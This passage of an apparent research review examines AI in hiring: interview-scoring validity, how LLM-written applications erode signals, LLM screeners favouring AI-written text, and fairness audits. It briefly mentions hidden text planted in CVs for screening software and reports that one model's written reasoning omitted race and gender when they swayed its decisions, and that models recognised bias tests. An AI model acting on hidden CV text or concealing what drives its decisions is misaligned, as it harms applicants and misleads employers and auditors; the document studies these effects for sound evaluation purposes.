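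In a model of new jobs that included all three scores, a one-standard-deviation increase in the software's score was associated with a gain of 6.4 points, compared with 5.1 for an automated CV score and 0.8 for the recruiters' score. Avery and colleagues therefore overstate the software's advantage over CVs when they describe its scores as generally at least twice as predictive as either the recruiters' scores or CV-based measures.

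An articulate person may also impress many employers and then perform no better than anyone else. Many of the largest US companies used the same interview platform, so some applicants may have got their new jobs from employers that used its scores. In that case, the scores would predict employment partly because they had helped determine who was hired.

### How human raters went wrong

Avery and colleagues looked for habits that might have made the recruiters' scores less informative. The first was anchoring, or letting an early impression influence later judgments. A recruiter's scores for the second to fifth answers all correlated above .80 with the score for the first. For the software, these correlations were between .49 and .56. Adding the scores for later answers improved the software's prediction of who would get a new job but barely changed the recruiters' prediction.

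The recruiters clearly did not judge each answer separately, but the first answer may not have influenced their scores more than the others did. Their scores for later answers correlated just as strongly with one another, which would also happen if recruiters formed a general impression over the whole interview and scored every answer to match it. An employer could reduce either problem by having raters score every applicant's first answer before moving on to the second.

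Recruiters also gave lower scores in the late morning and higher ones towards the evening. Better applicants were not concentrated in the evening, since recruiters received the interviews in random order and the software's scores for the same interviews stayed level across the day. The recruiters' scores became less predictive of later employment as the day went on.

Recruiters gave nearly half of the interviews a score between 3 and 4 out of 5, which made it hard to tell good applicants from very good ones. Recruiters who used more of the scale seemed to predict employment better, but this is weak evidence because the comparison included only four recruiters.

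### Which results measure decision quality

Most of the results in these experiments are other people's hiring decisions, which are poor evidence of decision quality.

| Outcome | Experiment | Result | Does it measure decision quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job offer | AI interviewer, Philippines | 9.7% with AI, 8.7% with a recruiter | No, it is the recruiter's own decision |
| Passing the next interview | AI reports, micro1 | 46% with reports, 29% without | No, it is a hiring manager's opinion |
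| Passing the next interview | Live hiring, micro1 | 54% with AI interviews, 34% without | No, for the same reason |
| Employed after a month, among all applicants | AI interviewer, Philippines | 5.4% with AI, 4.6% with a recruiter | Partly, because it also rises when the firm hires more people |
| Employed after a month, among those who started | AI interviewer, Philippines | 82% in both groups | Yes, but only briefly |
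| Productivity of hires | AI interviewer, Philippines | No decline | Yes |
| New job within a year | Recorded interviews, US | 7.2 points per standard deviation for software, 3.9 for recruiters | No, it reflects other employers' decisions |

Only the call-centre experiment followed people into the jobs they had applied for. By the two measures closest to decision quality, people hired after AI interviews were about as good as those hired after human interviews. The larger differences are all in outcomes that another interviewer or employer decided.

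### Better information or a different pool

AI interviews can change who gets hired by giving recruiters more information about each applicant or by changing which applicants remain in consideration. The first micro1 experiment isolates the effect of information because everyone in it had already finished the AI interview. The comparison of software and recruiters also isolates this effect because both scored the same answers.

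The second micro1 experiment combines both effects. Its estimate is 2.5 points higher than that of the first experiment, but the standard error of the difference is about 14 points, so nobody can tell whether the dropouts helped, harmed or made no difference. The group invited to AI interviews was also much larger, which gives a recruiter more good candidates to choose from. Aka and colleagues calculate that this could explain up to 4.5 points of the gain.

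The AI interviews in the call-centre experiment were short and available immediately, so they may have kept applicants who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The effect on the applicant pool seems to depend a lot on whether the software replaces a wait for a recruiter or adds a 40-minute task before anyone has looked at the application.

A rough calculation shows how much more informative an interview must be than a CV to make up for the applicants it deters. Suppose 1,000 people apply for ten jobs. If they only have to confirm their interest, 850 continue and the employer chooses the top ten by CV score. If they have to record an interview, 400 continue and the employer chooses the top ten by interview score. The calculation also assumes that dropping out is unrelated to ability, which is roughly what the CV scores in the US experiment suggest.

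| Method | People left | Average standardised score of the ten hired | Validity | Gain in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV score | 850 | 2.61 | .20 | 0.52 |
| Recorded interview | 400 | 2.34 | .20 | 0.47 |
| Recorded interview | 400 | 2.34 | .30 | 0.70 |

At a validity of about .22, the recorded interview produces hires as good as those chosen by CV. An employer with this many applicants can lose half of them and still hire better people if the interview predicts performance even slightly better than the CV does. The calculation leaves out the time of the 390 people who recorded an interview and were not hired.

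Small employers have much less room for dropouts. If 20 people apply for ten jobs and only 40% record an interview, two of the jobs stay empty.

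## Whether the scores hold up when applicants use AI

A validity figure describes the applicants in the study at the time they were assessed. If a score worked because good applicants wrote better answers, it can stop working once a chatbot writes everyone's answers.

### Why a good signal can fail

Economists explain this with a theory of signalling that Michael Spence published in 1973. Applied to a cover letter, the argument runs as follows.

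1. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but can see the letter.
2. A good letter takes effort. The applicant has to read the advertisement, work out what the employer needs and explain how she would provide it.
3. This effort comes more easily to people who know the work.
4. Able applicants therefore write better letters on average, and an employer who favours good letters tends to hire better people.
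5. An LLM can write a good letter for anyone in seconds. Weak applicants start sending good letters too, so the letters no longer show who is able.

The last step depends on whom the AI helps most, as Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, point out. In their model,

letter quality = effort + expertise + boost from AI + noise.

The table applies this model to invented numbers. Expertise and noise each have a standard deviation of 1, and so does the AI boost in the last three rows. Effort makes no difference because everyone in the model chooses the same amount.

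| Effect of AI | Correlation between letter quality and expertise |
|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | .71 |
| Everyone gains equally | .71 |
| Gains vary, but not with expertise | .58 |
| Experts tend to gain more | .75 |
| Novices tend to gain more | .35 |

If AI improves every applicant's letter equally, it does no harm, because employers can expect better letters from everyone. Letters become less informative when AI helps weak applicants catch up with strong ones, but they can become more informative than before if it helps strong applicants more.

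### Job proposals before and after ChatGPT

Freelancer.com is a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on the site from January 2021 to July 2024. They used an LLM to score about 1.6 million of the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one addressed the particular job. Proposals that freelancers had copied almost word for word from their other applications got no credit for addressing the job.

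Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $25.67, on jobs that paid $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to prefer higher-scoring proposals, because among the freelancers they hired, each extra point was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating.

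By spring 2024, a better proposal was worth only $14.85, and a proposal's score no longer predicted five-star work. Proposals written with the site's own AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. The time a freelancer spent on an application still predicted good work, but employers couldn't see it, and proposals written with the AI tool scored slightly lower when freelancers spent more time on them. Even before ChatGPT, freelancers spent only about a minute and a half on an average application.

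To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and then simulated it without the information in proposals. In this simulation, the most able fifth of freelancers won work 19% less often and the least able fifth won it 14% more often. The real market had not lost all of that information by 2024, when better proposals still helped a little. The researchers also inferred ability from freelancers' prices and effort, so the figures depend on the model's assumptions.

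Employers' results changed much less. After ChatGPT's release, the job completion rate was 99% of the earlier rate. Employers may have chosen worse coders while LLMs made coding easier, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Employers in the simulation also lost almost nothing, because they paid lower prices for the less able freelancers. An employer that offers everyone the same salary would not get this saving.

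Employers on the site adjusted fairly quickly. Before ChatGPT, three extra points on the proposal score raised the chance of being hired by 30% to 40%. The increase fell to about 10% after the site introduced its AI tool in April 2023. A scoring model trained on the 2021 proposals, with its weights left fixed, would still have given high marks for tailoring in 2024.

### How much accuracy employers lose

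Cowgill and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy in a 2023 experiment. They asked 343 people to write pitches in a field they had worked in and in one they had not, first without ChatGPT and then with the option to use it. About half the writers applied for jobs in data science or consulting, and the others pitched business ideas to investors. Then 801 evaluators with relevant experience estimated the chance that each writer had worked in the field. The researchers told the evaluators which pitches involved ChatGPT.

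Cowgill and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT increased screening errors by 4% to 9%, but these figures make the practical loss sound larger than it was. The 4% is an increase in the evaluators' uncertainty, and the 9% comes from a logarithmic scale, which gives a lot of weight to changes in small errors. The average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When applicants used ChatGPT, the share of evaluators' judgments that were confident and right fell from 22% to 19%, and the share that were confident and wrong fell from 17% to 16%.

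The evaluators also had very little accuracy to lose. Even without ChatGPT, their average squared error was higher than the 0.25 they would have gotten by answering "50%" every time.

Among writers from countries where English is not the main language, ChatGPT helped experts more than novices, which made the evaluators more accurate. This fits the model's prediction that AI can make applications more informative.

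The main opposing result comes from a much larger experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), two of whom consult for the online labour market they studied. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires* covers nearly half a million jobseekers. Those who got help with their CVs were hired 8% more often, at 10% higher wages, and the researchers found no evidence that their employers were less satisfied.

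The tool in this experiment suggested improvements to spelling and grammar, according to an MIT Sloan article by Blumberg, and did not use generative AI. Wiles and colleagues think clearer writing helps employers recognise ability. A corrected CV still contains the applicant's own account of her experience, whereas an LLM can write that account for her. So the experiment is good evidence that correcting mistakes doesn't harm employers, but it doesn't show that AI-written applications are harmless.

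Two other studies suggest that generative AI helps weaker applicants most, which is the pattern that causes the harm in the model. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) also studied Freelancer.com and found that access to the site's AI tool made cover letters more tailored and brought more callbacks. People who had written poorly before improved most. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that LLMs improved weaker applicants' letters most, but this did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using LLMs placed more value on good letters written by people.

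### LLM screeners and AI-written applications

An LLM that screens applications may reward polished prose, which a recruiter can learn to ignore. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs from before LLMs were common and had several models write a new opening summary for each. Each model then chose between its own summary and the applicant's. After adjusting for several measures of writing quality, the researchers found that the larger models preferred their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. A gap of 82 points means the model chose its own version about 91 times in 100.

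Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists in 24 occupations, with ten applicants competing for four places. Five applicants used the same LLM as the employer to write their CV summaries, and five wrote their own. Those who used the LLM were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. At the top of that range, they would take about 2.5 of the four places on average, instead of the two they would get without any bias.

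"Self-preference" is a slightly misleading name for this, because the models mostly seemed to prefer AI-written summaries to human ones. GPT-4o tended to choose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own, and Llama 3.3 70B showed little preference between its own summaries and other models' in the analysis that adjusted for writing quality. An applicant therefore gained more from using an LLM at all than from guessing which one the employer used.

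The researchers tried two remedies. One was to tell the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the summary. The other was to add two small models and combine the votes of all three. The figures show the preference, in percentage points, for the main model's own summaries over human ones.

| Model | Original gap | With the instruction | With voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
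| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

Voting looks like the better remedy, but much of its effect may come from adding noise. Replacing the two small models with coin tosses would still have cut GPT-4o's gap from 82 points to 41, but it would also have halved any preference for the stronger applicant. The small models had only 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and even Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from the same family, was poor at choosing the better CV in the test by Castleman and colleagues. An employer should therefore check that voting doesn't make the screener worse at choosing the stronger applicant.

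The models in these tests are old, and they saw only the summaries when choosing between pairs. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a more realistic setting. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of the models scored the applications out of 10. When the scoring models saw only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most favored writer, gained 0.45 points on average. When they also saw the CV, this advantage shrank to 0.12 points. The models' preference for their own letters ranged from 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash to almost nothing for Claude Haiku 4.5.

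For each job, Pagan and colleagues then gave the 25 stronger candidates letters written by one model and the 25 weaker candidates letters written by another. In the worst pairing, the mismatch pushed about 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half. That is about the same as the effect of ordinary noise in the scoring, since adding letters by the same model for everyone already displaced about two of the 25.

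The least popular letters came from two small models that run on a laptop. Pagan and colleagues worry that this penalises people who can't pay for a better model, though the concern seems weaker where good chatbots have free versions. All the candidates in their study used AI, so it doesn't show what happens to people who write their own letters.

When the models were given only the letter, its similarity to the job advertisement raised the score more than any other feature. Employers on Freelancer.com had learned to give tailored letters less weight because anyone could now produce one. An employer that uses an LLM to assess letters may be bringing back a signal that its own recruiters would discount.

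AI polish can also change rankings unpredictably. Chen and Xiao (2026) found in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* that small open models reversed 29% to 46% of their choices between candidates after changes in presentation, including AI polish. A cruder tactic is to add hidden text to a CV, which software reads but people don't see. Employers can reduce this risk by comparing the text the software extracts with the visible page.

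### Tests and recorded answers

Tests that applicants take at home have the same weakness. Current LLMs can answer most ordinary reasoning questions and write a sensible reply to a question about a difficult customer. Applicants have always been able to guess what a personality questionnaire is looking for, so AI probably changes less there. Campion found that research has yet to answer many of the questions about how far AI help undermines remote assessment.

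Even a few cheats can do a lot of harm, because they all end up at the top of the list. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs and take an ability test with a validity of .31. Some of them get top marks by having an AI answer the questions, but they would do the job no better or worse than the average applicant.

| Applicants who cheat | Cheats among the 100 hired | Gain in average performance |
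|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.54 |
| 20 (2%) | 20 | 0.46 |
| 50 (5%) | 50 | 0.32 |
| 100 (10%) | 100 | 0 |

The gain is measured in standard deviations above the applicant average, as in the earlier examples. If one applicant in ten cheats perfectly, hiring by test score is no better than hiring at random. Real cheating would do less damage if some cheats made mistakes or were good at the job anyway. An employer would not find this problem by checking the test on staff hired before chatbots existed.

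Applicants can also use AI in recorded interviews, by asking a chatbot the question and reading out the reply. This matters a lot for software that scores only the words, because a transcript won't show that the applicant is reading, which a human listener might notice.

### Applicants who expect an AI assessor

Applicants may also change their answers without using AI. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse reported in 2025 that people who were told AI would assess them presented themselves as more analytical.

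Applicants may change their answers when they know an AI will assess them. If this shifts everyone's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. But applicants have different ideas about what the software scores highly. Someone applying to be a nurse might play down her warmth because she expects an algorithm to favour logic, and lose out to someone who didn't think about it. A model trained on interviews with human interviewers could also score answers meant for a machine inaccurately. An employer can test whether applicants change their answers by telling a random half about the AI before they answer and the other half straight afterwards, then comparing the answers.

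### Replies and their costs

Live follow-up questions are one defence against AI-prepared answers. An applicant who has memorised a chatbot's account of a project may struggle to explain why she chose one method over another. In the AI interviews studied by Aka and colleagues, some applicants could not show skills listed on their CVs. However, applicants can also use a chatbot to answer follow-up questions during an interview. The platform automatically scores each interview for signs of cheating, but the experiments tested the value of the interview reports, not how well the software detects cheating. The main drawback is that many applicants never finish such an interview.

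Supervised tests deal with cheating more directly. Testing everyone in person would be expensive, but an employer can use the remote test to choose whom to retest. In the example with 50 cheats, retesting the top 100 would expose the cheats but leave only 50 honest applicants for 100 jobs. Retesting the top 150 would also include the 50 honest applicants the cheats had displaced. If the retest caught every cheat, the gain would return to about 0.54, but 150 applicants would have to travel to a supervised test.

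Work samples predict performance about as well as ability tests, but an employer has to design and mark them for each job. Applicants who complete a sample at home can give it to an AI as easily as any other written task. The employer can supervise the sample, or let everyone use AI and judge the finished work. Allowing AI makes sense if employees would use it in the job, because checking and correcting its output is then part of the work. But the existing research is on people working without LLMs, so an employer would need new evidence that the AI-assisted version predicts performance.

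Finally, a developer can retrain the model on recent applicants. This corrects outdated weights but can't recover information that the applications no longer contain. If tailoring an application to the job no longer predicts good work, a retrained model can at best give it no weight. Retraining also takes time, because the employer has to hire people who applied with current AI tools and wait to see how they perform. If the employer measures performance after one year, the newest applicants in the training data will have applied more than a year ago, and the chatbots may have changed again since then.

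Developers could look for a new signal that is still hard to fake. Time spent on the application still predicted good work on Freelancer.com in 2024, and the site can measure it. But once applicants learn that it counts, they could leave the page open without working on the application.

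## Whether the scores treat groups more fairly than recruiters do

A biased tool can still make hiring fairer if the recruiters it replaces are more biased, so the tool should be compared with those recruiters.

Economists measure recruiters' discrimination by sending employers fictitious CVs that are identical except for a sign of identity, usually the name. In a US experiment published in 2004, CVs with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than the same CVs with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts the gap in callback rates in that experiment at about 3.2 percentage points. In a later experiment with 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms, the gap was 2.1 points, or 1.6 after adjusting for the employer and type of job.

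*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 140 studies in 30 countries have found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring is widespread and has changed little over time. It also cites a meta-analysis that found at least as much discrimination against older, disabled and less attractive applicants.

Direct comparisons of software with recruiters have produced mixed results. The interview software that Avery and colleagues tested shortlisted more women and minority applicants than recruiters did, but the ordinary CV model that Li and colleagues tested would have cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half.

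### How bias gets into a score

Amazon abandoned a CV tool whose training label favoured men. Anzenberg, Chandrasekar and colleagues report in *Evaluating the promise and pitfalls of LLMs in hiring decisions* that the tool learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", which served as a stand-in for the applicant's sex.

Developers can delete one word that suggests an applicant's gender, but many other words suggest it too. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, cite research that found words like "cared" and "volunteered" more often in women's CVs, and words like "repaired" and "competed" more often in men's.

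LLMs respond to similar clues. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymous CVs, naming an alumni network at either a historically Black university or a mostly White one of similar standing. That line changed how often some models recommended an interview.

Bias can also come from too little data on a group. Suppose 40 of a call centre's 4,000 past hires have a stammer. If long pauses usually go with poor service, a model will mark everyone down for pausing, even if pauses don't predict poor service among those 40. A test on 800 held-out workers would include only about eight people with a stammer, so the mistake would barely affect the model's overall accuracy.

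Errors can also arise before scoring begins, because most interview software works from a transcript. If speech recognition transcribes an applicant's answer incorrectly, the software scores words she never said.

### The four-fifths rule

US federal guidelines from 1978 supply the usual test for adverse impact. An employer divides one group's pass rate by the highest group's pass rate. If this impact ratio is below four-fifths, or .80, the employer has reason to investigate.

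The ratio depends heavily on how many people pass. Suppose scores follow a bell curve in two groups, and one group's average is 0.14 standard deviations lower. The two sets of scores would overlap almost completely, and a random member of the lower-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other 46% of the time.

| Pass rate, higher-scoring group | Pass rate, lower-scoring group | Impact ratio |
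|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | .95 |
| 50% | 44% | .89 |
| 10% | 7.8% | .78 |
| 1% | 0.7% | .68 |

The same score passes the test comfortably when half of applicants get through and fails it when only the top 10% do. Anzenberg and colleagues, who work for the vendor Eightfold, counted everyone who scored at or above the median as selected, which is much more lenient than most competitive hiring. An employer should therefore ask vendors for the ratio at the cut-off it plans to use.

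Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, found that the cut-off can change which group does better. They had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants if only a 5 counted as a pass, and worse if a 4 was enough, though these estimates were imprecise.

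Small numbers make the ratio unreliable. Suppose a fair lottery fills 50 places from two large groups of equal size. About 48% of the time, the split would be 28 to 22 or more uneven, which gives a ratio of .79 or lower. An employer that looked only at the ratio would then suspect bias even though the lottery was fair.

A low ratio also doesn't show what caused it. One group may have had stronger applicants, or the other may have received unfairly low scores. To separate these explanations, researchers compare applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent identity.

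### What happens when only the name changes

Audits of LLMs adapt the fictitious-CV experiments. Researchers give a model the same application under different names and compare the results.

Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models on more than 500 CVs in nine occupations. These models turn each document into a list of numbers and rank CVs by their similarity to a job description. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each real teaching application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. An, Huang and colleagues, in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), used about 361,000 CVs. Gao and colleagues asked 14 LLMs for yes-or-no decisions on 24,024 pairs of CVs.

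Karvonen and Marks added realistic details about the employer. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five current models on hiring, lending and medical triage. Keita and colleagues asked models to estimate a suitable salary for each applicant.

| Audit | Models | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three embedding models | White names in 85% of tests, Black names in 9% |
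| Gaebler and colleagues | Eight LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet | Women and minority applicants, moderately |
| An and colleagues | Several LLMs, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | Women did better, Black men worse |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | White names by 2.1 points, men by 1.9 |
| Gao and colleagues | Models from 2024 to 2026 | Nobody, or Black names by up to 3.0 points and women by up to 5.8 |
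| Karvonen and Marks | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and others | Black and female applicants, by up to 12 points |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two others | No clear difference |
| Keita and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and three others | Men, with salaries 1.0% to 2.8% higher |

Most of the gaps in pass rates are about as large as the gaps in recruiters' callback rates in the fictitious-CV experiments, and many run in the opposite direction. But a gap in percentage points is hard to interpret without the pass rates. A two-point gap gives an impact ratio of .96 if 50% of the favoured group pass, but .80 if only 10% do. In the 2004 experiment, recruiters called back so few applicants that a 3.2-point gap gave a ratio of about .67.

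### Why the audits disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of names. Wilson and Caliskan first chose White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, to reflect the US population. When they chose names that were similarly common, the result reversed, and the models favored Black names in 52% of tests and White names in 22%.

The models may therefore have been responding partly to how familiar a name was. The first result is still a concern, because real Black applicants may well have rarer names and would lose out either way. But the cause matters to developers, because a model that scores unfamiliar names lower could also mark down White applicants who have them.

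The same LLM can also look biased in opposite directions. GPT-3.5 favoured minority applicants when rating teachers in Gaebler and colleagues' study, but favoured White names when making yes-or-no decisions in Gao and colleagues' study. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier CV audits of the same version of ChatGPT. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

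Gao and colleagues attribute the change of direction in their results to newer training methods. Developers adjust LLMs after the initial training, partly to stop them from repeating prejudices, and may have overcorrected. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, suspect the same cause for their own results. The explanation is plausible, but GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only 2023 model in Gao and colleagues' study, so the evidence for a change between generations depends heavily on one model.

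Karvonen and Marks found that instructions not to discriminate worked well in simple tests, but the bias returned once they added a company's name, location and description of its culture to the prompt. In one model, Mistral Small, the gap went from 2 percentage points to 11 in favour of Black applicants.

Removing Meta's statements about diversity, the suspected cause of the gap, made little difference. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap for the leading models, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. When Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision because of an applicant's apparent race or gender, its written reasoning never mentioned either.

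The wording of a job advertisement can have a similar effect. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models and found that women got lower scores when the advertisement used "agentic" language (words about qualities such as drive and independence). Language about cooperation partly reversed the effect.

The effect of a CV's wording can also be mistaken for an effect of gender. In the salary study by Keita and colleagues, the male versions contained words like "decisive" and the female versions words like "empathetic". The researchers then gave both versions the same description. Where the name, title and pronouns still had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. The rest came from the descriptions, which real applicants could change.

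Bias also varies by industry. Wang and Wu (2024) found in *JobFair* that seven of ten LLMs were biased against men in at least one industry, and that the bias was strongest in healthcare.

### What the newest audit can rule out

Vohra and Ravikiran's results are the most relevant to current models. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a clear effect once they allowed for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the difference between Black and White applicants' pass rates was −0.2 percentage points (plausible range −0.5 to +0.2), far smaller than the gap in either of the US experiments with recruiters.

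The order in which candidates were listed mattered at least as much as their names. Being listed first of four raised a candidate's rank by about a tenth of a place. An employer can remove this advantage by shuffling the list and averaging several runs.

In the standard test for bias, the CVs are identical except for the names. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models four such CVs, the models ranked them equally every time. But when asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The researchers therefore also used disguised tests, in which the candidates' qualifications varied, and these didn't reveal any clear bias in hiring either.

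This is good evidence that leading models in 2026 don't react much to names in simple prompts. But Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without details of the employer, and those details brought out the bias in Karvonen and Marks's tests. Current models might therefore not pass a test with a real employer's prompt.

An employer can run that test itself, using its own prompt, advertisements and cut-off. In the audit of GPT-3.5, the two CVs in a pair got different decisions about 6% of the time. At that rate, an employer would need roughly 1,100 pairs to have a good chance of detecting a gap of two percentage points between groups. Testing that many pairs would take months with recruiters but is easy with software.

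Passing a test that changes only names would not prove that the whole system is fair. Gaebler and colleagues point out that software that deletes names before scoring would pass even if it went on to penalise other signs of race or gender. Relying on reviewers to catch the remaining bias is also risky. The University of Washington reports that the 528 participants in the experiment on biased advice showed little bias unaided but mirrored the AI's bias when they saw its recommendations.

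Scores can still differ between racial groups after names are hidden. In Eightfold's study, researchers removed names and contact details from about 10,000 real applications, then had LLMs rate them. The lowest impact ratio between racial groups ranged from .64 to .81, depending on the LLM, compared with .957 for Eightfold's own model. The LLMs may have used other clues to race, or the groups may have differed in qualifications, and the ratios alone don't show which.

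### Age, disability and accent

Most name audits do not test for age or disability bias. Gao and colleagues, for instance, gave both applicants in each pair the same age. Hiding a date of birth does not hide an applicant's age, because dates of education and a long work history reveal it.

In a 2024 study of GPT-4, mentioning disability-related awards lowered a CV's ranking. Wilson and Caliskan report that CVs with these awards ranked first in only 25% of cases, even though an award should normally help. Instructions about inclusion reduced the bias in a customised version of the model. That is encouraging, but instructions against racial and gender bias stopped working when Karvonen and Marks made the prompts more realistic.

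Accent matters most in recorded and live AI interviews. Speech recognition tends to make more mistakes with accents that are rare in its training data. A mistake might turn a technical term into nonsense or drop the word "not", and software that scores only the transcript cannot recover the meaning. A human listener may also struggle with an accent, but can replay the answer or ask the applicant to repeat it.

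Even a small effect could matter. If transcription errors lowered non-native speakers' average score by 0.14 standard deviations and the top 10% passed, the impact ratio would be .78, as in the table above.

A name audit cannot detect bias caused by speech recognition errors. Gaebler and colleagues used speech recognition to transcribe the teachers' recorded answers, then made eight versions of each transcript with different names. Any transcription errors were the same in all eight versions, so they could not affect the comparison. To measure the effect of these errors, an employer could have people correct the transcripts of perhaps 200 native and 200 non-native speakers, rescore them and see whether one group's scores rise more.

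Even with perfect transcription, the software can penalise an applicant's dialect, because an accurate transcript preserves it. Keita and colleagues cite a study in which LLMs suggested less prestigious jobs for people who used African American English.

### How overall equality can hide gaps

Laboratory audits test one model at one step, but Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, studied a whole hiring process at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. The agency's staff search for candidates on a platform called TalentClue, review the results and send shortlists to employers. The records cover about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from 2017 to 2022. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, a company that audits AI systems.

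Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked less equal in Galdón-Clavell's breakdown.

| Group of jobs or candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time jobs | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.0% | 11.9% | .76 |
| Jobs paying €15,000–€24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | .79 |
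| Jobs paying over €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | .83 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | .77 |

An average can hide gaps like these if men and women are considered for different jobs. Suppose that 80% of women's pairings and 50% of men's were for part-time jobs. At the actual shortlisting rates for full-time and part-time work, women's overall rate would be 11.5% and men's 11.8%, a ratio of .97. An auditor who saw only the overall figures would miss the gap in full-time jobs.

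Candidates aged 55 and over were missing from the data altogether, although they made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. They may not have registered, or the searches may have excluded them, since staff could filter by age and sex. Someone may also have removed them while preparing the data, which would explain their total absence at least as well as discrimination would.

The shortlisting rate was 3.5% for non-binary candidates and 11.9% for men, but there were only 285 records for non-binary candidates. The records did not include candidates' skills or experience, so some of the gaps could reflect differences in qualifications.

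The study can't show whether TalentClue made hiring more or less fair, because nobody recorded which filters the staff used or whom the search left out, and there was no comparison with hiring done without the platform. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, but overall shortlisting rates halved in the same period, which would shrink a gap in percentage points anyway. The study shows that an employer should check impact ratios separately for each kind of job and repeat the check over time.

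### The trade-off between validity and diversity

Employers often want both the most accurate selection method and a diverse group of hires. These aims can conflict because some methods that predict performance, most notably ability tests, also produce large gaps between groups.

Suppose an employer can combine an ability test with a structured interview. The revised validity estimates are .31 for the test and .42 for the interview. The group gaps are invented for illustration, with one group scoring 0.80 standard deviations lower on the test and 0.25 lower in the interview. For simplicity, the example also assumes that the two scores are otherwise unrelated.

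| Method | Validity | Gain from hiring the top 10% | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview alone | .42 | 0.74 | .63 |
| Interview plus test at a quarter of its weight | .48 | 0.85 | .43 |
| Weights that predict performance best | .52 | 0.92 | .25 |

The gain is in standard deviations of job performance, as in the earlier examples. Adding the test raises the average hire's performance, but it reduces the lower-scoring group's chance of passing, relative to the other group's, from about two-thirds to a quarter.

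The revised estimates lowered the validity of ability tests much more than that of structured interviews, so an employer gives up less by leaving the test out than earlier estimates suggested. The estimated validity of selection as a whole fell only slightly. Sackett and colleagues averaged the validity of every possible combination of five common methods, and the average fell from .51 to .47.

Machine learning lets developers adjust many inputs at once. They can drop the ones that widen the gap and add little accuracy, or change what the algorithm minimises when it fits the model:

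prediction error + λ × (difference between the groups' average scores)².

If λ is zero, the algorithm optimizes only for accuracy. As λ rises, it shifts weight away from inputs on which the groups differ. The gap usually narrows quickly at first, because some inputs with large gaps can be replaced by others that predict nearly as well and have much smaller gaps. After that, each further reduction in the gap requires a larger loss of validity.

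The employer's loss depends on why the gap exists. If the training label is biased, the loss may not be real. In the earlier example of supervisors who underrated staff with a regional accent, the score that ignored accent matched their ratings less closely but predicted real performance better. A developer who checked the score only against those ratings would wrongly conclude that ignoring accent had made the model worse.

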